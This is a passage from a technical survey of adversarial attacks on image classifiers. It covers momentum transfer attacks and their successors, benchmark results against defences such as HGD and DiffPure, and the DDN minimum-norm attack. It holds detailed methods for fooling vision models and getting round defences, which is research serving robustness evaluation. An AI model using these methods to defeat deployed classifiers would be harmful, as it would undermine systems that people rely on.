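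*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) offers a third explanation, based on how the parts of a perturbation work together. Two changed pixels interact if their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper proves that momentum perturbations have smaller interactions than perturbations from a plain multi-step attack. A perturbation that depends on many pixels acting together in one network may lose its effect when another network combines them differently. The proof covers a simplified attack that adds up running averages of the raw gradients and has no sign step, so it does not directly apply to the version that won the competition.

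## Later momentum attacks and how far their examples transfer

MI-FGSM computes each new gradient at the current image. Most of its successors keep the running sum and the sign step but compute the gradient at a different point, or average it over several points. A smaller group changes the optimiser. The papers mostly follow Dong and colleagues' test setup, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255 and ten steps.

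### Choosing where to compute the gradient

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed a refinement of momentum that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Momentum will carry the search forward whatever the next gradient is, so their attack, NI-FGSM, first jumps ahead along the running sum and computes the gradient there:

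x′ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇L(x′ₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

NI-FGSM uses a gradient from further along the path, which can correct the running sum before the search overshoots. In tests with 4 to 16 steps, its examples transferred better than those of MI-FGSM at the same number of steps.

The length of NI-FGSM's jump depends on whether the program divides the gradient by its ℓ1 norm or by its mean absolute value, a choice that makes no difference to MI-FGSM. An Inception image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so dividing by the ℓ1 norm leaves entries of about 1/268,203, and the jump would move a typical pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level. The jump has a real effect only if the program divides by the mean absolute value. In that case, a pixel whose average-sized gradients have all pointed the same way for five steps jumps 8 levels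 ahead, although the next real step moves it by only 1.6.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running sum is the right direction for the jump. Their pre-gradient attack, PI-FGSM, jumps along the previous step's gradient alone:

x′ₜ = xₜ + α · g̃ₜ₋₁

Here g̃ₜ₋₁ is the gradient from the step before, and the rest of the update stays the same. They argue that the running sum carries too much old information to describe the image's current surroundings. (An unrelated patch-wise attack has the same initials.)

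Their enhanced momentum attack, EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at eleven points instead of one. The points are evenly spaced on a line through the current image in the direction of the previous step's average gradient. The attack averages the eleven gradients, normalises the average and adds it to the running sum. With only one point, it is the same as MI-FGSM. Transfer rises quickly as the number of points grows to eleven and slowly after that.

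Variance tuning, from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), samples in every direction. Its "variance" is a difference between two gradients, the average over random points near x and the gradient at x itself:

V(x) = average of ∇L(x′, y) over x′ near x, minus ∇L(x, y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇L(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The correction pulls each gradient towards the typical gradient in the neighbourhood, which steadies the direction when the loss surface is bumpy. The variance comes from the previous step. If it came from the current image, the two copies of ∇L(xₜ, y) would cancel and the attack would follow the neighbourhood average. The version built on MI-FGSM is VMI-FGSM.

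### Replacing the optimiser

Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, built an attack on it called AI-FGM. With ĝₜ for the ℓ1-normalised gradient, each step computes

mₜ₊₁ = β₁ · mₜ + (1 − β₁) · ĝₜ

vₜ₊₁ = β₂ · vₜ + (1 − β₂) · ĝₜ²

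sₜ₊₁ = mₜ₊₁ / (√vₜ₊₁ + δ)

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + αₜ · sₜ₊₁ / ‖sₜ₊₁‖₂)

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v enlarges the moves of pixels with small gradients. The attack has to drop the sign function because √v is always positive, so s has the same sign as m, and taking the sign would bring back MI-FGSM's direction. The step size αₜ also shrinks, which should stop the attack from oscillating around a maximum. With β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the first of ten steps is about three times as long as the last.

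### The gains over MI-FGSM

The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3, first against Inception v4, which was trained normally, and then against Inc-v3-ens3, which was trained with ensemble adversarial training. Each row compares an attack with MI-FGSM, using results from the same paper. The VMI-FGSM figures come from Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), who re-ran several of these attacks for *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*.

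| Attack | Measured by | Gradients per step | Inception v4: MI-FGSM → attack | Inc-v3-ens3: MI-FGSM → attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | Wang, Lin and colleagues | 1 | 44.5 → 51.9 | 13.4 → 13.4 |
| PI-FGSM | Wang, Lin and colleagues | 1 | 44.5 → 60.2 | 13.4 → 14.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | Wang, Lin and colleagues | 11 | 44.5 → 72.7 | 13.4 → 20.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | Ge and colleagues | 21 | 51.0 → 74.8 | 22.6 → 41.6 |
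| AI-FGM | Yin and colleagues | 1 | 54.3 → 60.7 | 13.9 → 17.0 |

MI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4 ranges from 44.5% to 54.3% across the three papers. All three use the same surrogate, target, budget and number of steps, so the spread must come from the choice of images and details of the code. The spread is larger than the gain from AI-FGM or NI-FGSM, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

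The gains also depend on the surrogate. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, Yin and colleagues measured success rates of 73.5% for MI-FGSM and 74.6% for AI-FGM against Inception v3. The two sampling attacks gain the most, but they compute 11 and 21 times as many gradients. Which of the two does better depends on the target model. When Ge and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM did better against Inception v4 (80.7% versus 74.8%) and VMI-FGSM did better against Inc-v3-ens3 (41.6% versus 33.0%).

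### Flat maxima and the other explanations

Dong and colleagues credited momentum's success to steadier directions, and Chen and colleagues later traced much of it to larger perturbations. The sampling attacks prompted another explanation, that examples transfer better when the search ends on a flatter maximum. Two networks trained for the same task have similar loss surfaces, but their peaks do not line up exactly. An example on a broad plateau of the surrogate's loss is therefore more likely than one on a narrow peak to have a high loss on another network.

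Ge and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the steepest gradient near the adversarial example:

maximise L(x_adv, y) − λ · max ‖∇L(x′, y)‖₂ over x′ near x_adv

Computing that maximum takes too much computation, so they used a randomly chosen nearby point instead. The penalty raised the success rate of I-FGSM by 5.3 points and that of MI-FGSM by 7.2, on average over seven other networks. Flatness therefore helps an attack without momentum. The larger gain for MI-FGSM also counts against the idea that momentum works mainly by finding flat maxima, because the penalty should then have helped MI-FGSM less than I-FGSM.

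The full method, PGN, avoids second derivatives by mixing the gradients at two neighbouring points, averages over 20 random samples and adds the result to MI-FGSM's running sum. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 90.6% of the time and Inc-v3-ens3 64.6% of the time. PGN samples from a region three times as wide as the perturbation budget, 48 brightness levels in each direction, so part of its success may come from using many noisy versions of the image. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer.

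A test by Wang, Lin and colleagues gives the steadiness explanation less support. They changed EMI-FGSM to sample along the running sum of gradients instead of the previous gradient. This should have improved the attack if a longer memory of past gradients were what mattered, but it made the attack considerably worse. Sampling at random around the image also did worse than EMI-FGSM against ordinary networks, though slightly better against adversarially trained ones. Every variant still accumulated gradients over the steps, so the experiment shows only that extra history in the sampling direction does not help.

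A penalised attack might transfer better simply because it makes larger perturbations. Chen and colleagues' comparison at equal perturbation size predates PGN. Running PGN and MI-FGSM at matched ℓ2 norms would show whether the penalty itself improves transfer or whether the larger perturbations explain the gain.

Flatness is also not enough by itself, because the loss can be flat around an unaltered image that the network classifies with confidence. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) therefore argues that an attack has to keep the loss high as well as flat. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) fits this view, because its attack reaches a region of higher loss than variance tuning does and transfers better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates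 for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplies some of the missing theory by bounding an attack's risk on the target, meaning how far the attack falls short there, by its risk on the surrogates plus a term for how much the models differ. On this analysis, earlier attacks reduce only one of the two terms.

### One protocol for a hundred attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Most untargeted attacks used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate and ran for ten steps on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them through attention.

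There were also five defences. One is an adversarially trained network. HGD is the denoiser with which TsAIL won the 2017 defence track, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean the image before classification. The table gives success rates, with the convolutional and transformer targets averaged and the surrogate left out:

| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Adversarially trained | HGD | DiffPure |
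|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| AI-FGTM (Adam-style) | 45.0 | 21.4 | 40.5 | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9 | 24.7 | 40.8 | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 22.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 19.1 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 67.3 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 44.5 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 44.3 |
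| MI-FGSM with DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 19.9 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 88.9 |

MI-FGSM is now a weak baseline. Of the 26 other gradient-based attacks in the comparison, only five have a lower average success rate. Nesterov's look-ahead adds about five points to the success rate on convolutional networks and two on transformers. The benchmark's Adam-style attack, which is related to AI-FGM and uses tanh where MI-FGSM uses the sign function, does slightly worse than MI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues see such results as a sign that many papers compared their attacks with baselines that were too weak.

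Sampling the neighbourhood matters much more. The best gradient-based attack is MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024). It looks for flat maxima by raising the loss in the worst parts of the neighbourhood. All these attacks take ten steps in the benchmark, but they compute different numbers of gradients. VMI-FGSM computes about 210 per image and MI-FGSM ten, so some of the difference comes from extra computation.

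Changes outside the optimiser can raise success rates as much as changes to it. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient, and adding it to MI-FGSM raises the success rate on transformers from 22.8% to 40.5%. Attacking four convolutional networks together raises it to 54.4%. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations when computing gradients, reaches 94.8%. MI-FGSM is now used mainly as a component of other attacks, since the benchmark makes it the default optimiser for most attacks that change the input, the loss or the surrogate.

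Targeted attacks have also improved, though unevenly. L2T, which learns combinations of image transformations, made the four transformers output the chosen class on 41.5% to 93.6% of images with 300 steps. Its success rate on the adversarially trained network was 0.2%, compared with 45.2% for OPS.

### What a transfer test can show about a defence

A transfer test can refute a claim of robustness, but it is much weaker evidence for one, because the result depends on the attack used. HGD looks more robust than the adversarially trained network under MI-FGSM, failing on 17.9% of images compared with 40.6%. Under MEF, however, HGD fails on 86.7% and the adversarially trained network on 47.6%.

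The attack success rate against the adversarially trained network is about 40% and hardly changes between I-FGSM and MEF. The benchmark counts every misclassification as a success, so much of that 40% probably comes from images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Subtracting each network's error rate on clean images would give a fairer comparison of the defences.

The same thing had happened to HGD in 2019, when Lin and colleagues made adversarial examples on four undefended networks and tested them on six defences, including the top three from the NIPS competition. The attacks they compared had no access to the defences. MI-FGSM fooled HGD on 36.9% of images, while NI-FGSM combined with three input transformations fooled it on 96.1%. The average across all six defences rose from 38.9% to 90.3%.

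A defence can resist transferred examples and still have almost no robustness against a direct attack, because even the best transfer attack does not use the defence's own gradients. The ensemble-trained networks, for example, resisted transferred examples but fell to iterative white-box attacks. An attacker who can read HGD's weights could compute gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together, but the table has no results for that attack.

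Transfer tests can also exaggerate what an outsider could achieve. The surrogates and targets in these experiments are all ImageNet classifiers, so the attacker implicitly knows what data the target learned from and which classes it uses. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that both kinds of prior knowledge inflate transfer scores. A 90% success rate on the benchmark may therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who knows nothing about the target. A low rate, such as 10%, is little evidence of how well an attacker with the target's weights would do.

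## The decoupled direction and norm attack

The momentum attacks all search inside a fixed budget. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and in 2018 the standard one for ℓ2 was Carlini and Wagner's. It may need tens of thousands of gradients per image, which makes tests slow and rules it out for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues designed the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) to find similarly small perturbations in about a hundred gradients.

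### The Carlini–Wagner penalty attack

Gradient methods cannot work directly on the requirement of a wrong prediction, because the predicted class changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace that requirement with a penalty and minimise a single sum:

‖δ‖₂² + C · f(x + δ), where f(x + δ) = max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

In the untargeted form, f is the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class while the classifier is still right. Once the classifier errs, f is zero and no longer pushes the perturbation further. The targeted form uses the lead of the strongest other class over the target. The constant C sets the weight given to reducing the lead relative to shortening the perturbation.

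The pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can be any list of real numbers because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Clipping the image after every step would be simpler, but it interferes with optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective gives any value past the limit a zero gradient, so the search gets no signal to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner minimise the sum with Adam, which found perturbations of the same quality as plain gradient descent in far fewer steps.

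A simplified case shows why C is hard to choose. Suppose that the true class's lead falls in a straight line as the image moves away from the original, at a rate a per unit of distance, and reaches zero at distance b. At a distance d from the original, where d is at most b, the sum is d² + C·a·(b − d), which is smallest at d = C·a/2. If that value is below b, the search stops short of the boundary and the attack fails. The attack therefore succeeds only if C is at least 2b/a. An image with b = 0.8 and a = 2 needs a C of at least 0.8, while one with b = 0.1 and a = 10 needs only 0.02. The attacker does not know a or b in advance.

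Setting C very high for every image does not solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner found that when C is large, the early steps follow whichever direction reduces f fastest and ignore the distance, which leads to a worse solution. The smallest C that produces an error was usually the best choice. It gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%.

The attack therefore runs a binary search over C for each image, with a complete minimisation at every value. Rony and colleagues' experiments used nine values of C per image, with up to 10,000 steps each. On MNIST the best C ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values, as the formula 2b/a predicts when the boundary lies further from the image.

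The penalty approach also explains why Carlini and Wagner avoided cross-entropy. The average gradient of cross-entropy was about 2^−20 around the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A C large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example.

### DeepFool's linear approximation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already found a way to do without C. Their starting point is a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks the class by the score's sign. The shortest route to an error goes straight across the boundary, and a formula gives it exactly:

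r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 2, the perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), with length 0.4.

A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the approximate boundary, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the nearest boundary. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

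On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the older penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. However, DeepFool stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image and never checks whether a smaller perturbation would also work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest one.

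### How DDN separates direction from length

DDN goes back to cross-entropy, written L below, and drops the penalty. It starts with no perturbation and a radius ε₀ = 1, and each step k does the following:

1. It computes the gradient g of L at the current image xₖ₋₁. A targeted attack uses the loss on the target class and reverses the sign.
2. It rescales the gradient to length α, so that the step is α · g / ‖g‖₂.
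3. It adds this step to the current perturbation, which gives a new perturbation δₖ.
4. It sets the new radius. If the classifier misclassified xₖ₋₁, εₖ = (1 − γ) · εₖ₋₁. If the classifier was right, εₖ = (1 + γ) · εₖ₋₁.
5. It stretches or shrinks δₖ to exactly that length: xₖ = x + εₖ · δₖ / ‖δₖ‖₂.
6. It clips every value to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds it to one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

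After the last step, DDN returns the misclassified image that lies closest to the original.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and the prediction only to adjust its length. Suppose the current perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the classifier is still right, so the attack increases the length to 1.05. If the gradient is (3, −4) and α is 0.5, scaling the gradient to length α gives a step of (0.3, −0.4). Adding the step to the perturbation gives (0.9, 0.4), and stretching that to length 1.05 gives (0.96, 0.43). A gradient of (0.003, −0.004) would have led to the same point because it has the same direction.

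Cross-entropy causes DDN less trouble than it causes a penalty attack. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance term in a penalty attack, but DDN has no distance term. The 500,000-fold growth of the gradient does not matter either, because the second line of the algorithm discards the gradient's size. However, if a very confident network's gradient has been rounded to exactly zero, normalisation cannot recover its direction.

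The prediction in the fourth line comes from the same pass through the network that supplies the gradient, so adjusting the length requires no additional pass.

The fifth line differs from the projection in PGD, which only shortens perturbations that are too long. DDN puts every perturbation on the surface of a sphere around the original image, lengthening it when necessary, so the prediction at each step directly tests one radius.

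The step length α falls along a cosine curve from 1 in the first step to 0.01 in the last. If the perturbation has length 0.8, a step perpendicular to it turns it by about 51 degrees at the start and by less than one degree at the end. The search therefore tries very different directions early on and settles on one later.

In Rony and colleagues' text and diagram, each step starts from the point on the sphere. But their printed pseudo-code, taken literally, adds each step to a sum that is never shortened, so it would average gradients over the whole run, much as MI-FGSM does. The description above follows the text.

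The attack settles where the sphere touches the decision boundary. The loss gradient there points directly away from the original image, so adding it leaves the direction unchanged and only the radius still changes. Every closest point on the boundary meets this condition, but so can a point that is closest only within its own neighbourhood, so DDN may stop there. DDN always starts from the original image, so running it again gives the same result.

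Rounding an adversarial image to 8-bit values can weaken or erase a small perturbation. An Inception image has 268,203 values, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.38 changes a typical value by only about a fifth of a brightness level. If the perturbation were spread evenly, rounding would erase it completely. Carlini and Wagner round once at the end, and if the rounded image is less effective, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. DDN rounds in every step, so each success it records is already a valid 8-bit image.

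### Why the radius changes by 5%

The factor γ has to be large enough for the radius to reach very near errors in the steps available. The smallest change that an 8-bit image can record is one level in one value, which has a norm of 1/255. Any change below 1.5 levels rounds to that, so the radius has to fall below 1.5/255, or 3/510. If every one of K steps shrinks it, this requires

ε₀ · (1 − γ)^K < 3/510, or γ > 1 − (3/(510 · ε₀))^(1/K)

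With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501, which Rony and colleagues round to 0.05.

Once the radius reaches the boundary, it goes back and forth across it. One step down and one step up multiply it by

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ²

which is 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. Each pair of steps therefore lowers the radius by a quarter of a percent, so the back-and-forth movement is itself a fine search.

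Suppose that the boundary lies at distance 0.8 in the current direction, that the direction stays fixed, and that rounding has no effect. The original image is classified correctly, so the first step raises the radius from 1 to 1.05:

| Step | Radius | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.9975 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.948 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.900 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.855 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.812 | wrong |
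| 7 | 0.772 | right |
| 8 | 0.810 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.770 | right |
| 10 | 0.808 | wrong |
| … | … | … |
| 18 | 0.8004 | wrong |
| 19 | 0.760 | right |
| 20 | 0.798 | right |
| 21 | 0.838 | wrong |

From step 6 to step 18, every second radius causes an error, and each of these is 0.25% smaller than the one before. At step 20 the upper radius falls below 0.8, so the classifier is right twice in a row. The radius then rises to 0.838, and the slow decrease begins again. The smallest radius to cause an error so far is 0.8004, which is 0.05% beyond the boundary. The remaining 80 steps of a 100-step run reduce it only to 0.8003, at step 98.

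In a real attack the direction changes too, so the boundary distance falls as the search finds better directions, and the radius shrinks with it. Longer runs help by giving the search more steps to find these directions. With 1,000 steps the formula would allow a γ of about 0.005, but Rony and colleagues kept 0.05 for every run length.

### Results on undefended networks

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with Carlini and Wagner's architectures and used a pretrained Inception v3 for ImageNet. DDN had the same settings throughout. The long Carlini–Wagner runs used the original paper's settings, with nine values of C and up to 10,000 steps for each. For a 100-step version, Rony and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and C on each dataset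 and kept the best.

The table gives the untargeted results. The mean norm covers only successful attacks, while the median counts each failure as the distance to a plain grey image. The times are for 1,000 images on one graphics card. The table has no times for DeepFool because the available program ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

| Dataset | Attack | Success (%) | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients | Seconds |
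|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, long | 100.0 | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 99.4 | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4 | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100.0 | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, long | 100.0 | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
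| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 99.8 | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100.0 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, long | 100.0 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 100.0 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 287 |
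| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5 | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6 | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100.0 | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

On ImageNet, 100 steps of DDN took just under ten minutes, while the long Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours, about 215 times as long. DDN missed four of the 1,000 images with 100 steps and fooled the network on all of them with 300. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly better, with a mean norm 4% smaller than DDN's after 100 DDN steps and 2% smaller after 1,000. On CIFAR-10, DDN had the smaller norms at every run length.

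The clearest evidence for DDN is a comparison in which it and the Carlini–Wagner attack each ran for 100 steps. DDN found smaller perturbations on all three datasets, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the Carlini–Wagner settings for each dataset, which favoured that attack.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The long Carlini–Wagner attack had a mean norm of 0.469, worse than the 0.380 of DeepFool, a much simpler and faster method. Carlini and Wagner had reported the opposite order for the same architecture, with 0.32 for their own attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Each comparison probably included a badly tuned or badly implemented attack, since the papers' use of different images is unlikely to explain such large differences in both directions. Rony and colleagues did not tune the long Carlini–Wagner runs, and on ImageNet these stopped after an average of 21,309 of their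 possible 90,000 steps, which may have been too soon. DDN is clearly faster, but its advantage in perturbation size on ImageNet is partly due to a weak baseline.

DDN did not clearly beat DeepFool on ImageNet either. Its mean norm was smaller than DeepFool's only with 300 steps or more, and its best median, 0.319, was well above DeepFool's 0.266. For a typical image, then, there was an error closer to the original than the one DDN found.

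### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues ran every image against all nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and against 100 randomly chosen classes on ImageNet. The table gives two mean ℓ2 norms, one over all target classes and one over each image's hardest target. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, average | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, hardest | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, hardest |
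|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, long | 1.948 | 2.537 | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 2.094 (86.9%) | 2.606 (31.7%) | 0.310 (99.3%) | 0.416 (95.8%) | 1.772 (96.7%) | 2.300 (66.2%) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.976 | 2.601 | 0.293 | 0.417 | 1.026 (99.98%) | 1.707 (99.5%) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.951 | 2.535 | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.844 | 1.224 |

On CIFAR-10, the long Carlini–Wagner attack had the smallest norms, by 2% to 7%. On MNIST, the two attacks were nearly equal once DDN had 1,000 steps.

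The mean norm over successful attacks can be misleading. On the hardest MNIST targets, the 100-step Carlini–Wagner and DDN attacks have almost the same mean norm, about 2.60, but Carlini–Wagner succeeded on only 31.7% of the images. DDN succeeded on all of them, so its mean includes the images on which Carlini–Wagner failed.

The ImageNet figures for the long Carlini–Wagner attack come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, which used a different sample of images. Repeating the test with 100 target classes for each of 1,000 images would have taken the same graphics card about 148 days at the speed of the untargeted runs. DDN needed 300 steps to get a smaller average norm than the published one (0.90 compared with 0.96), but 100 steps were enough to get a smaller norm for the hardest targets.

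Targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, because the nearest misclassification is rarely the target class. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which introduced a competing attack, also ran DDN on six networks. DDN's median norms ranged from 0.15 to 1.95 for untargeted attacks and from 0.58 to 2.89 for targeted ones.

### Adversarially trained networks and stronger rivals

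The choice of attack matters more when the network has unusual gradients or is harder to fool. Rony and colleagues ran the same three attacks on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. On the MNIST network, the mean perturbation norm was 4.96 for DeepFool, 2.08 for the long Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.84 for DDN with 1,000 steps, although DDN found no adversarial example for 0.4% of the images. On the CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 1.49, 0.69 and 0.67. DeepFool alone would have made both networks look more than twice as robust as the other attacks did.

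DeepFool can also overestimate the robustness of undefended networks. Rony and colleagues attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet with no adversarial training. At a budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool, 0.2% under Carlini–Wagner and 0.1% under DDN.

On the undefended MNIST network, accuracy at a budget of 1.5 was 45.2% under DDN and 42.1% under Carlini–Wagner. Accuracy fell to 40.8% when using the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image.

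Newer attacks have since overtaken DDN on some of these tests. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack called ALMA, which returns to a penalty but adjusts its weight automatically at every step. They compared it with DDN and others on several networks per dataset, both ordinary and adversarially trained. The typical median norms, with 1,000 steps for ALMA and DDN, were:

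| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| ALMA | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no MNIST figure because it fooled one adversarially trained network on only 3% of images. DDN, which replaced it, was much more dependable, with an overall success rate of 99.8% on the four MNIST networks. However, DDN's perturbations on ImageNet were more than 40% larger than ALMA's. They were also larger than those of FMN, a 2021 attack that extends DDN's approach to other norms and whose median perturbation was 0.36.

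DDN's range also narrows when it has few steps. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) tested attacks on adversarially trained networks and found that DDN and the paper's own attack, BP, beat the others. But with only 20 steps, DDN's success rate fell on MNIST and ImageNet, and on ImageNet its perturbations were much larger than BP's. The radius rule may be one reason. At γ = 0.05, 20 steps can raise the radius from 1 to at most 2.65 or lower it to at least 0.36, so DDN cannot reach a boundary farther away than 2.65 and overshoots one much closer than 0.36. The formula for γ gives about 0.23 for a 20-step run, which would widen the range but make the final search coarser.

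Researchers still include DDN in collections of attacks, though it now adds little to the best collections. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) put it in a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, six of which work in the ℓ2 norm. They built combinations by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the estimate of robustness most for the computation it used. At each of three limits on computation, every ℓ2 combination included ALMA and none included DDN.

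### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

Rony and his colleague Luiz Hafemann also entered DDN in a public contest that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues organised for the 2018 NeurIPS conference and describe in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020). Unlike in the 2017 competition, attack programs could query each model, up to 1,000 times per image, and see the predicted class but not the probabilities or gradients.

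The contest used 64 × 64 pixel images from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It had tracks for untargeted attacks (96 participants), targeted attacks (63) and robust models (352). An attack's score was its median ℓ2 distance against the five best models, with a failed attack counted as a uniform grey image, so the contest rewarded minimum-norm attacks. A model's score was the median of the smallest perturbations that the five best attacks found for each image. The final round used 500 secret images.

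Rony and Hafemann's team, JeromeR, won the untargeted track and came third in the other two. (Its entry in the robust-model track was a classifier trained with DDN.) Its attack worked in three stages:

1. It ran DDN and a single gradient step on each of eleven surrogate networks, which gave 22 directions in which to change the image.
2. It followed each direction outwards from the original image, querying the target at larger and larger distances until the prediction changed. A binary search then located the boundary more exactly.
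3. It took the shortest successful perturbation and refined it with the boundary attack, a random walk along the decision boundary that needs only the model's predictions.

The method takes the perturbation's direction from the surrogates' gradients and its length from the target's outputs, which is a new way of separating the two. This removes the need to guess the length, as in plain transfer attacks, where a perturbation that is slightly too short fails and one that is too long scores badly.

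Rony and Hafemann also found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions. In one test against an adversarially trained DenseNet-161, following the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 reached the target's boundary at a much smaller distance than following the gradient of an ordinarily trained one. Four of their eleven surrogates were adversarially trained with DDN, and two more with ensemble adversarial training.

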